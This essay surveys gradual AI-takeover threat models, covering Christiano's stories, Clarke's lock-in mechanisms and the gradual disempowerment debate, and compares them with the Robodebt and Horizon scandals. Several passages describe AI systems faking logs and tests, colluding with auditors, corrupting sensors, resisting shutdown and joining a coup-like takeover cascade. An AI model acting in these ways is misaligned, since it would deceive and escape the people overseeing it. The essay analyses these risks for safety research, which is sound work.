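The British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software that Fujitsu developed for local post offices, failed in a similar way and took longer to put right. Bugs made it look as if money was missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. About 1,000 were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, which summarises the first findings of the public inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams. He concluded that Fujitsu employees knew the system had errors and that Post Office officials should have known.

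A court ended the Australian scheme, but British juries and magistrates prolonged the error for years by convicting people of thefts that existed only in the accounts. More than 500 subpostmasters sued as a group in 2017 and won a £58 million settlement, most of which went on legal fees. The scandal reached the wider public only in January 2024, through a television drama. Parliament then passed a law under which the Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions, as reported in The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

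The official explanation is still incomplete. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) covers compensation and the suffering of the victims, including 17 first-hand accounts set out by Williams. The inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025) lists urgent recommendations on compensation. The inquiry has not yet published its findings on the Post Office's culture and the government's oversight, which is where one would look for the reasons the error lasted. A complete answer can evidently take decades even when the disaster is over and the witnesses are available, so it would be unfair to expect one from a forecast.

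### What a gradual story has to add

Neither Robodebt nor Horizon used machine learning. Robodebt's central error was a division calculation, and Horizon was ordinary software with bugs. Neither system could learn to hide its mistakes. People hid them instead, but they left behind emails and draft advice for investigators to find, and both scandals eventually came out.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody can study a scandal that never came out. Still, Robodebt and Horizon show that a crude system can keep doing great harm for years after people notice. They don't show that the harm can become permanent, which Christiano's story requires. To show that, a writer would have to explain why each of the ordinary ways of correcting an institution would fail.

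| Channel | How it corrects errors | What a gradual story might claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | Someone harmed sues, and a judge orders a change | Victims cannot show what harmed them, or nobody can carry out the order |
| Press | Journalists compare official claims with people's experience | AI systems shape both the claims and what people believe about their own lives |
| Audit | An outsider checks the records | The auditor relies on the same systems, or on others with the same fault |
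| Elections | Voters remove the people responsible | Every possible government depends on the systems |
| Competition | Customers or countries turn to a rival | Rivals use the same methods, or fall behind without them |

Robodebt provides little evidence about competition, because a welfare recipient could not take her claim to another department. The 2022 election helped to explain the failure, because the new government set up the royal commission, but it did not end the failure, because averaging had stopped more than two years earlier.

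The claims in the table also have to be plausible together. If each of the five channels had an even chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all five would fail only about 3 per cent of the time. A good story therefore needs a common cause for the failures. Robodebt had one, at least in part, because the departments controlled the information that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and the public needed. The Federal Court cases overcame this by forcing the government to either defend averaging openly or give it up. In an AI version, the common cause could be that the systems supply all the evidence anyone would use against them. The story would then have to account for evidence from elsewhere, such as Mia's payslips or the hospital records in the police example.

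Common failure would still not be enough, because a late correction can work. When the Solicitor-General finally said that averaging was unlawful, ministers could still switch it off, and the department went on paying benefits without it. The government could refund the money, though it could not undo the suffering. A gradual loss-of-control story needs a reason why officials could not do the same, for instance that nobody could run the department without the system, or that the system did not obey the order to shut down.

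Smaller versions of the first problem already exist. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, 2026) reports a think tank's warning that Australia uses an automated tool to set the level of home care for older people, and that staff may not change its results even when they are wrong. The people best placed to catch a mistake early therefore cannot correct it. But Parliament could restore the staff's discretion, and one of its members has introduced a bill to regulate such tools. Christiano's story begins to differ from Robodebt only when passing a law like that would no longer help.

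## Did fuller versions of the 2019 account supply the missing steps?

Several people, including Christiano, rewrote or extended the 2019 account over the next few years. The first was Ben Pace, whose 2020 summary cut the post to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth. Pace also tried to make the story more concrete. In his summary of Part I, the public sees figures showing GDP rising quickly, crime down, life satisfaction up and Congress popular. In reality, crime continues and nobody builds the new things counted in GDP.

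Pace also describes people living miserable lives behind the figures. Christiano probably did not have this in mind, since people in his story do get richer for a while. Misery also makes it harder to see why nobody corrects the errors, because miserable people have good reason to distrust favorable statistics. Pace answers that giving up the technology would mean living an even more extreme version of Amish life, which hardly anyone considers. That explains why nobody abandons AI, but not why people don't repair it while continuing to use it.

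### Five ways to get stuck

*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) mainly addresses why the errors last. Nobody dies in Part I of the 2019 account, so Clarke reasoned that it describes a catastrophe only if it ends in lock-in, a state that the people in it can no longer reverse without giving up more than they are willing to. Of the five mechanisms Clarke proposed, competition, regulatory capture and honest disagreement delay a correction, while dependence on the AI systems and opposition from them could make the situation permanent.

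Clarke's example of competition is an American police department that uses a crime-prediction program biased against people of colour. Nobody knows how to write fairness into the program. The department has a crime target and a limited budget, and the software is cheaper than hiring staff to think about bias. A chief who dropped the software might see reported crime rise and his career suffer.

This short example gives a deployer, a decision and a reason the decision stands, which is more than the 2019 account does for any of its cases. But Rohin Shah asked whether the decision was a mistake, since someone with complete power and a long view might prefer less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm to more crime, higher costs and biased officers. Clarke accepted this, and added that each such choice could entrench the software or set a precedent, which would matter more once the systems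 were more capable.

The second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. Clarke cites the $17 million Facebook spent on lobbying the American government in 2019. Honest disagreement is a subtler mechanism. People who think things are going well will have figures to support their view, because those are the figures the systems are raising, while their opponents may have only a feeling that the world is worse than it could be.

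To explain dependence, Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would attack the research, but they would be unlikely to switch the power off. If AI did the work of doctors and lawyers, people would probably have closed most medical and law schools, so nobody could take the work back quickly.

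Opposition can be mild, with systems doing so well on the figures that people never suspect anything, or open, with systems resisting being switched off because that would lower their scores. Clarke thinks much depends on how general the systems are. A police service that aims only to minimise the complaints it receives before the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to run a ten-year campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system might divide its critics or cut the funding for research into better AI.

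Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the world would stay with the limited kind of system, because the money and military advantage to be gained from one that can plan far ahead on open-ended problems create strong pressure to build it, even if many such systems together ruin everybody. Donald Hobson thought that almost any simple goal, pursued hard enough, would leave no room for people in the universe, though things might go wrong more slowly for decades first.

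### The historical parallels

Two of Clarke's three precedents are climate change and the adoption of farming. Competition, lobbying (five oil companies spent €251 million on it in the EU from 2010) and doubts about the science all delayed action on climate change, although the damage is irreversible for physical reasons. Farming arguably made life worse for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. But farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, and after some generations they could not have fed themselves by hunting and gathering.

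The third precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand, which Shah thought fitted surprisingly well. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe needed guns because tribes with guns devastated those without. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it under an 1863 law, and fought wars. By 1872 they had much of the control over the country's future.

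New Zealand is the best of the three parallels because it shows people losing control to others who were useful to them. But it depends on the British having their own aims and an army. It therefore fits Part II, or a version of Part I in which the AI systems fight back, but it is a poor parallel for software that merely increases the wrong metric.

All three cases also ended in lock-in, and Clarke suggests looking for cases that didn't. Ozone depletion is an obvious candidate. Manufacturers profited from the chemicals that caused it, the science was uncertain for years, and refrigeration seemed to depend on the chemicals, yet countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out. So people can still correct a problem when the first four mechanisms are all present.

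One reader of a later overview of AI risks made a similar argument about the whole list. Competition and honest disagreement already exist, and it is unclear why they should become impossible to overcome. Regulatory capture is a problem of bad companies more than of misaligned AI. People can depend on AI in general without depending on a faulty version of it. For example, YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback without giving up recommendations. People would be unable to make such repairs only if the systems opposed them, and in that case the systems would be seeking power.

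The *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), a survey of written accounts of AI catastrophe, reaches much the same view. Its reviewers found Part I less believable without an adversary, since people might keep producing acceptable proxies. They noted that Christiano's later comments suggest he had imagined power-seeking in Part I too. So the most popular reading of Part I, in which nothing resists correction, lacks a convincing reason for the errors to last.

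Clarke's exchange with Shah exposed another gap. Clarke had argued that people who tamper with measurements tend to get caught. For example, American police forces that used CompStat, a system for tracking crime and police activity, underreported crime to improve their figures. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Clarke thought a machine-learning system doing this would be harder to catch.

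Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people one at a time need not make an institution more opaque, though replacing a whole institution with a single system might. A commenter called Ofer countered that it is easier to learn why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can ask the editor. Clarke had been picturing AI replacing whole institutions, but agreed that Part I sounded more like AI replacing individuals and admitted to being "pretty confused about what this would look like". Eighteen months after the original post, Clarke, who had set out to clarify it, still couldn't say whether the police force in the story had one AI system or many.

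### A story about sensors

Tampering had also come up in the discussion of *What failure looks like*. Carl Shulman asked whether an AI trained to produce videos that people approve of would interfere with the camera. Christiano thought that most routes to this would pass through stages with hints of corruption, which a weaker AI could notice and mark down. He expected that safeguard to fail eventually, but quite late.

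In 2021 he wrote a much longer story about how alignment might fail. He called it informal and said it assumed a harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years, though he guessed this could take anywhere from three to thirty.

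The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They design robots and new AI systems, and they invest money based on audits by other AI systems. Defence contractors use them to design drones, and the US Department of Defense uses them to decide what to buy. Everything still more or less makes sense to people. The defence establishment mainly worries that the boom might go faster in China.

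Then the designs become too complicated for anyone to say why one robot is better than another, so people judge by results: whether the shareholders get paid, whether customers like the product, and whether the cities survive in war games. This leads to specific failures. Someone's AI financial adviser puts his money in a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter with no revenue behind it. In a war game, the drones corrupt the communications so that everything in a city looks fine, then let the enemy take it.

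People fix all of these problems. They penalise the adviser heavily if a fraud comes to light later, correct the audit and train on the corrected figures, and check the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices, with a hundred others watching any camera that someone might corrupt. The systems learn that early signs of success are only clues, and that they must also keep anything from looking wrong next year.

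Meanwhile the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives get their talking points from AI. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Untraceable drones become capable of theft and kidnapping, so cities need automated defences. New rules then make attacks traceable, and the attacks stop, though nobody understands how the rules work.

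At first, watchdogs (AI systems trained to find dangers) can explain why a development is worrying, and people act on the warnings. Eventually people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. An ordinary AI auditor reports no problem, while one trained to be suspicious always reports one but can't demonstrate it in terms people can follow. Investigators take a factory apart and find machinery whose purpose they can't determine.

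The story ends when the monitoring meant to detect problems breaks down and no report shows the failure. The AI systems insert vulnerabilities into sensors, destroy some of them, seize the data centres, and fill the records with good news for ever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

This version explains much better than the 2019 account why correction fails. The audits fail because AI does them, the press and other watchdogs fail because nobody can assess their warnings, and competition with China makes a unilateral halt too expensive. Most of this happens because machines built the sensors through which people see the world. Christiano even considers someone who goes to look for herself. He says little about courts or elections, although people who are healthy, prosperous and fairly content may have little reason to turn to either.

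The decisions are clearer too. The most consequential is to penalise each failure people discover. This is sensible each time, but it teaches the systems to avoid only the failures people would discover, which matters once the systems become better at hiding failures than people are at finding them. The story can also be tested, because it includes ordinary, recognisable frauds near the beginning. If developers trained systems not to collude with auditors, and those systems then stayed honest in new situations where they could collude safely, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's mechanism.

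Readers still found gaps. One asked why there was no real war in a period of such upheaval. Christiano replied that he was following the trend of the past 70 years and that the crisis is short. The same reader thought the society in the story was far too competent, which Christiano had already conceded. He sketched an alternative in which AI commits widespread fraud, people yell at each other, and civilisation falls apart much earlier.

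Wei Dai expected other disasters to come first, such as nations and political factions driving everyone mad with AI propaganda. Christiano replied that the AI in the story is aligned well enough to protect people from this, since a defender about as capable as the attacker can usually recognise a manipulative message. Wei Dai still objected that an AI might imitate an ordinary conversation about ethics in which neither the listener nor his AI can identify the mistake.

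He also asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to solve alignment. Christiano said they do, but it wasn't clear their efforts would change the main dynamic. Wei Dai suggested that the story should explain what happened when they tried. This seems to me the largest gap in the story, given that its society spends so much effort on everything else. Christiano wrote that a lot depends on how the alignment work goes.

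The hardest question was why no inspector AI would expose a worldwide seizure of the cameras in return for a large reward, since the seizure would take a great deal of preparation. Christiano answered that people would act on any warning they could understand, so the plan must be one that doesn't look bad to them even after someone points out every catch. It might, for example, rely on tiny machines or on interactions between computer systems that nobody can work out or safely test. He called this one of the big ways in which the story was more pessimistic than his real expectations.

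He denied that the AI systems were all on one side. Marketing systems for McDonald's and Burger King would still compete for customers. But many AI systems might prefer a world in which people are deceived, and he had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate to create it. The story therefore does much better at explaining why people can't see the plan than at explaining who makes it.

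### Sorting the stories, and writing them year by year

By 2021 there were so many AI takeover stories that researchers found them confusing. Clarke and Martin compared seven of them in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), using three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems pursue. When the goals are wrong, they distinguish outer misalignment, where the training score rewarded the wrong thing, from inner misalignment, where the system learned a goal other than the one it was scored on. Christiano's sensor story has no sudden jump, many systems, and mostly outer misalignment, whereas Part II of the 2019 account depends on inner misalignment.

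Martin wrote in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* that the stories had given people more concrete ideas of what a takeover could look like, but that it was unclear how they related or what each assumed. Comparing the stories can't supply steps that the originals lack, but it does show which missing details matter. For example, changing the number of systems changes the story, while changing the country or the company may not.

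In a second post, the pair also looked at what separates a story that ends badly from one that doesn't. They call alignment "hackable" if people can keep systems behaving well by adjusting incentives and making small repairs. In the sensor story, and in the Production Web, a related story about automated companies, repairs work for a while and then abruptly fail because of hidden weaknesses. One of the two told a reader that the repairs fail in these stories because the pair were writing about takeovers, and that in reality repairs might keep working indefinitely. So even a complete story of this sort describes what failure would look like if repairs stopped working, but doesn't establish whether they would.

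The research group AI Impacts tried a different way to get more detail. Its AI Vignettes Project, begun in 2021, had people write short future histories for others to criticise. In the best known of these, Daniel Kokotajlo described 2022, then wrote 2023 as if his version of 2022 had happened, and continued this way to 2026. This format makes it hard to be vague, because the writer has to say what happens each year. But his story ended before any loss of control, and critics of the 2019 account wanted the later years filled in. He went on to co-write AI 2027, a longer scenario of the same kind.

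### Why would they all fail together?

The cascade in Part II was the vaguest passage of the 2019 account. Three years later, the *Threat Model Literature Review* still faulted it for not saying which systems people had automated or how those systems went wrong. Christiano described a mechanism for the cascade in a later workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*.

In the familiar setting, AI runs warehouses, data centres, law enforcement and most investment firms. Few people still understand these fields, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano expected this even in his optimistic scenarios, where the systems could take over together but don't want to.

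He then described ways a system might earn a good score dishonestly. It might flatter the person judging it, write code that fools the tests, or falsify logs. A more serious example is replacing the program that engineers use to log in to a server, so that nobody can find out what happened. In the most extreme case, all the systems together take control, and no human can ever mark them down. When people catch a system in a minor offence and penalise it, it may learn to behave well or to misbehave only when it won't be caught. Christiano said it was unclear which of these training would teach.

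A system that rebels by itself will lose, because the others will stop it or report it. Each system's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rest to do, much as in a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 systems run a country's infrastructure, and that people and loyal systems together can put down 40 rebels. A lone rebel gets shut down, but if 50 others are already in revolt, joining them is safe. The same systems, with the same goals, could stay obedient for years or rebel within a day. If a war then reduces the number of rebels that can be put down to ten, a few odd failures may be enough to convince the rest that human control is ending, and each system that joins makes joining more attractive for the next.

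This supplies much of what was missing, including why a shock matters and why the systems needn't have agreed on anything beforehand. It also partly answers Richard Ngo's argument that the most influential systems would police one another, since they would do so only until they expected the others to win. The mechanism still requires many systems to share the fault, which Christiano thinks is plausible if developers train all the most capable ones in the same way. Systems with varied goals, or ones that do quite well under human rule, would have less reason to join.

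Someone in the audience objected that people already depend on machines in this way, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed. Christiano found that plausible but not very important. He said the striking claim is that AI systems might *want* to take over. He thought that if every system trained by deep learning had turned against people at the time of the talk, people would probably have been fine.

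Another asked why a system would keep trying more and more dangerous things. Christiano didn't think it would escalate gradually, because any half-measure that people detected would be a mistake for the system. A third listener suggested avoiding the problem by having AI treat human feedback as evidence of what people want, instead of as a score to maximise. Christiano had no complete answer. He put the probability of his scenarios at tens of per cent, and said he knew of many plausible remedies but none that seemed great.

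Somebody also wondered whether AI might take over North Korea first. Christiano would be surprised by that, but he used the case to show how a warning could backfire. If developers added the event to the training data as an example of what not to do, the systems might learn that a takeover has to be bigger. He expected that researchers will probably be able to demonstrate something like it in a laboratory if the danger is real. He was less hopeful about how people would respond. He said they would not give up on language models even if a chatbot threatened to murder a user's family.

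| Rewrite | Who deploys which system? | Which decisions go wrong? | Why does nobody correct the errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace's summary | Sectors only | None in particular | Life without AI would be too primitive |
| Clarke | A police department, in one example | Keeping a biased program to meet a crime target | Five mechanisms, of which only AI opposition clearly prevents repair |
| Christiano's 2021 story | Investors, factory owners, cities, the US Department of Defense | Judging by results, then penalising only the failures found | People can't assess warnings, and no country can stop alone |
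| Clarke and Martin | Open, except for one system or many | Open | Small repairs may or may not keep working |
| Christiano's talk | Sectors only | Training away each failure that people catch | AI does the monitoring, and the systems fail together |

The rewrites are weakest on who deploys which system. Even the 2021 story does little more than name the Department of Defense. Christiano doesn't say which official lets software choose the drones, whether a general can overrule it, or who would have to agree before it got control of live weapons. He may think such details wouldn't change the ending, but reviewers in 2022 asked why governments wouldn't just require human decision-makers in the armed forces, and nobody can judge whether such a rule would hold without knowing who would have to break it. In the Robodebt case, it mattered a good deal that one department needed another's consent.

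## Is the 2025 gradual disempowerment argument more specific?

The rewrites of the 2019 account explain lasting errors best when they assume that the AI systems resist correction. Kulveit and colleagues try to avoid that assumption. They begin with a general claim about why institutions treat people fairly well today, then ask what happens when AI removes that reason.

### Why institutions serve people

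Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they use the word for economies and governments as well as for AI. They think today's institutions are fairly well aligned by this standard, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking, or choosing what to buy. But much of the alignment comes from the institutions' need for people to run them, which people rarely notice.

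A café sells coffee to ordinary people because they have money to spend, which they mostly earn by working. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI does the same work more cheaply, workers lose that income, and companies have less reason to make things for them. An employer who would rather keep her staff has to compete with others who replace theirs. As more people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which makes the AI more necessary.

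Culture works in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit on harmful beliefs will vanish if AI systems write, pass on and respond to most of what circulates. As a small early example, they cite Sydney, a volatile and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. People posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out much the same character in unrelated models.

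States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers who treat the population badly enough risk an uprising. AI could do the policing and much of the fighting, and help a government predict unrest and stop it early.

Trouble in one of these areas also spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing its staff can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could end up in one of two conditions. In relative disempowerment, they may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably, and the authors think this could end in human extinction.

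### Following the tax money

Tax is the clearest example of a fix for one problem making another worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments that depended on their citizens' taxes had a reason to educate them and give them political rights. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly's work on how European states formed.

A hypothetical government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on workers' pay and spending and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. It needs schools, roads and hospitals to keep the workers productive. If they all went on strike, it would lose four-fifths of its income, so it has to listen to them.

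Companies then replace most of their staff with AI. Taxes from workers fall to $15 billion, but profits grow so large that taxes on them bring in $285 billion. The government spends half the total on a generous income for everyone, as many people would recommend. Most citizens are better off than before.

Citizens have also lost their leverage. A general strike would now cost the government 5 per cent of its revenue, while the government could leave most people with nothing to live on by stopping the payments. Redistribution repairs the economy only by making everyone depend on the state, just as the state has less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Citizens still vote, but ministers rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and how to write them. The government gives up very little by restricting a civil liberty.

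The main evidence comes from rentier states, which rely on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their people. Their rulers can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. Kulveit made the same comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, where he said that oil states tend to be authoritarian. Norway is an exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their case doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

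This argument is abstract but not vague. It implies that governments will treat people worse as they need people less, and a democracy that lived on AI profits for a couple of generations without losing its liberties would be strong evidence against it. It does less well on the three questions. Any employer or government could deploy the AI. The early decisions are to replace staff, tax the profits and pay people an income, and none of them is a mistake at the time. The harmful decision comes later, when a government withdraws a right. Kulveit and colleagues don't say which right this would be, who would propose withdrawing it, or how the proposal would get past a parliament and the courts.

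*Gradual Disempowerment* has a better answer to the third question. According to the paper, nobody corrects the error because the people it harms have no economic leverage. But the victims of Robodebt had little leverage either, since many of them were on benefits, and a court still found in their favour. That may have been because most voters in their country work and pay tax, or because judges apply the law regardless of who funds the court. The disempowerment argument depends on the first explanation being the main one.

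### Would the people in charge lose power too?

Jedlička criticises the thesis on sociological grounds. Among AI safety researchers, the most detailed objection is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence this way. But he argues that if AI does all the work and people own the AI, the income goes to the owners. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He adds that a state that no longer needs its citizens still has people at the top. He concludes that the argument leads to a small group of people holding power, which is bad but different from humanity as a whole losing control.

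He also finds it hard to see how members of that small group, such as President Trump, President Xi and the heads of AI companies, would lose power if their AI does what they want. They could ask it for the truth and learn what was coming. There are few of them, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate. Davidson writes that the paper "doesn't get sufficiently concrete" on this point. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks people could leave much of the work until later, since a gradual process gives them time to study it and respond.

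A commenter on the authors' forum post about the paper had much the same difficulty, and asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. He expected that AI systems wouldn't lie egregiously, that they wouldn't get strong property rights before people were confident in their values, and that there would be no global war, and he asked which of these conditions would fail first. He also wanted a story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and AI systems ended up in control instead of shareholders or dictators. He asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why, if people were starving while their country built gold statues to AI gods, a politician wouldn't win an election by pointing this out.

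One of the authors replied that the condition on property rights would probably fail first, because AI systems would gain decision-making power in practice, whatever the law said. He also expected much of the harm to come from competition. A chief executive who notices that her company is doing something harmful can close a department, but this won't stop her rivals from doing the same thing. He could picture serious disempowerment without any of the three conditions fully failing, but he did not describe such a world step by step.

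Another author did offer a short sketch, in which a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want its basic instructions to put world peace first, and others want them to favour the country's own interests, so the AI gets a muddled mixture. Factions compete to edit the instructions. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure, and everybody else is permanently on the margins. The sketch includes who deploys the system and which decision goes wrong, details the longer argument lacks. But a faction of people might well be in charge at the end, in which case the sketch is an example of what Davidson expects.

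### Kings, officials and short-sighted leaders

Kulveit replied to Davidson that formal power often isn't real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the money is spent. The owners of AI companies could end up in a similar position.

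Kulveit also thinks that people who nominally run a state or a large company are often more like its servants. He argues that if a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, the humans will just approve whatever it proposes, but if it is loyal to the president personally, the country is turning into a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would fight. Davidson asked what would make the AI put the state above the people who hold office in it, and why those people wouldn't see the problem coming and change its goals. The thesis most needs to explain this step.

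On culture, Kulveit argued that money is a poor defence against bad ideas. He said anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson thought the comparison was interesting but imperfect, since people will own the AI systems that produce culture. He also pointed out that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that people would lose influence if ideas really ruined their judgement.

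A second co-author answered the question about leaders more directly. A leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and then his AI does as it pleases. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up with him, even if they cared more about the distant future. Competition between short-sighted people would be enough to cause this, even if every AI were obedient. The co-author added that leaders who wanted to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and there is no obviously right way to do so. Davidson replied that a leader who wanted to hand over power could hand it to an AI that represented his interests. One of their main disagreements is whether such an AI would be available and as competitive as the others.

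It also matters whether keeping people in charge is a one-time burden or a recurring one. In the discussion under the authors' post, one defender of the thesis asked readers to imagine two rival groups, one of which tells its AI to gain as much power as possible provided that its humans stay in control. He expected that group to lose out. His critic thought the precaution would be a one-time burden.

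As an invented example, suppose two companies are each worth $100 billion, and one is more cautious than the other. If the cautious company pays a single cost of 20 per cent and then grows as fast as its rival, it will always hold about 44 per cent of their combined value. If it pays nothing at first but grows at 8 per cent a year while its rival grows at 10, its share falls to about 29 per cent after 50 years and 14 per cent after 100. The gradual story depends on a continuing cost, such as this slower growth, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence about its size.

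Davidson then wrote a better story than the one he was criticising. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies spread over several geopolitical blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their systems. The AI doesn't seek power, but it spends much of what it produces on things no human values. People who use it anyway get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify using it. Firms sell AI that flatters its users, and drop honest systems that make them look bad. The blocs can't agree to stop, because none will let the others inspect its training data and code to check its AI. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that keeps more than 99 per cent of the value for its own purposes.

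This specifies the kinds of companies involved, the decisions they make and why they can't make a deal. Davidson found it more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Its weak point is that the AI has to be bad enough to waste nearly everything but not bad enough to sabotage attempts to improve it. Davidson doubts the AI could stay that way for years, much as Carl Shulman doubted the middle of Christiano's story.

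### The English aristocracy

David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, is a University of Toronto professor and former team leader at Anthropic. He offered a historical parallel in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing. They still mostly missed out on the new wealth, and Duvenaud understands that they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. The paper credits the example to Beren Millidge, who used it to argue that owning capital won't protect people during rapid technological growth.

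Duvenaud also mentioned the monarchy. When Kulveit used the same example, a reader of Davidson's notes objected that English kings didn't lose their power through a process too subtle to notice. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI of France was beheaded, after which British monarchs gave up power more peacefully. The reader thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering, which is close to the older takeover stories. The reader saw more promise in the example of aristocrats who read Voltaire and other critics and sometimes sincerely came to agree with them.

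The aristocracy is a better example than the kings, but it shows power passing from some people to others. The landowners didn't own the factories, whereas the owners of AI companies do own the new source of wealth, at least at first, so the parallel works only if ownership somehow stops giving them control. Duvenaud called this "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story" and said he had no decisive argument that people would fail to keep a small share forever, but argued that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

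He was more specific about what happens later. At first, he said, people might live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. After enough growth, land or energy becomes scarce again. A family with its own acre then looks criminally decadent, because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings whom many people find more deserving.

Duvenaud also supplied a step missing from the tax example. Governments can tolerate protests today because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks, the state would collapse unless it restricted protest. It would also no longer need people to travel freely to work. Duvenaud thus identifies a specific decision, limiting protest, and a reason for it that would apply to any party in power. A critic could still ask why a rich government wouldn't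 pay the protesters more, and Duvenaud accepted that people might persuade it to.

He thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely be interrupted, either because people get partway into it and then fail at alignment, or because a much faster takeover comes first.

### Hammers, budgets and councils

Some more recent accounts try to fill in the steps. CBS News illustrates the gradual disempowerment thesis with Hammer Co., an imaginary manufacturer. A technology company starts selling Hammer Bots, which make hammers faster than people, and AI agents that run the business side. The chief executive has known her workers' families for years and doesn't want to fire anyone, but a competitor buys the bots and customers want the cheapest hammer, so she fires everyone.

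This version is the clearest about who deploys the system, what she decides, and why she doesn't reverse the decision. But the story stops at the redundancies. She still owns the factory, she can still switch the bots off if she is willing to lose money, and her hammers are cheaper than before. The story illustrates the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues had already described, without adding a mechanism. The article comes closer to adding one when it quotes Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who says that people who stop practising a skill lose it, so there may be nobody who can fix things when they go wrong.

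Sahoo (2026) builds on that idea in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In this account, AI systems choose which information reaches governments and favour whatever attracts attention, so officials spend money on visible crises and neglect prevention. The economists and analysts who could have foreseen the next crisis leave because of constant interruptions, and the government, with fewer experts, hands more decisions to AI. Meanwhile the AI keeps pursuing the values it was given years earlier, and nobody is left who can argue for changing them.

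Sahoo's equation for this makes the step from delegation to helplessness exact. Let $C_t$ be the ability of people in an institution to question and change what the AI recommends in year $t$, and let $D_t$ be the share of decisions they leave to it:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \,(1 - 0.08\,D_t - 0.09\,U_t)$$

Here $U_t$ is 1 if people don't use their ability that year and 0 if they do. An institution that starts at 100, delegates half its decisions and keeps its staff practicing drops to 96 after a year. One that delegates everything and lets its staff go idle drops to 83 after a year and to about 16 after ten. Sahoo argues that below some threshold, rebuilding costs more than institutions will choose to pay. The model reaches this threshold after 15 to 20 years with these rates, 40 to 50 years with gentler ones and 8 to 12 with harsher ones.

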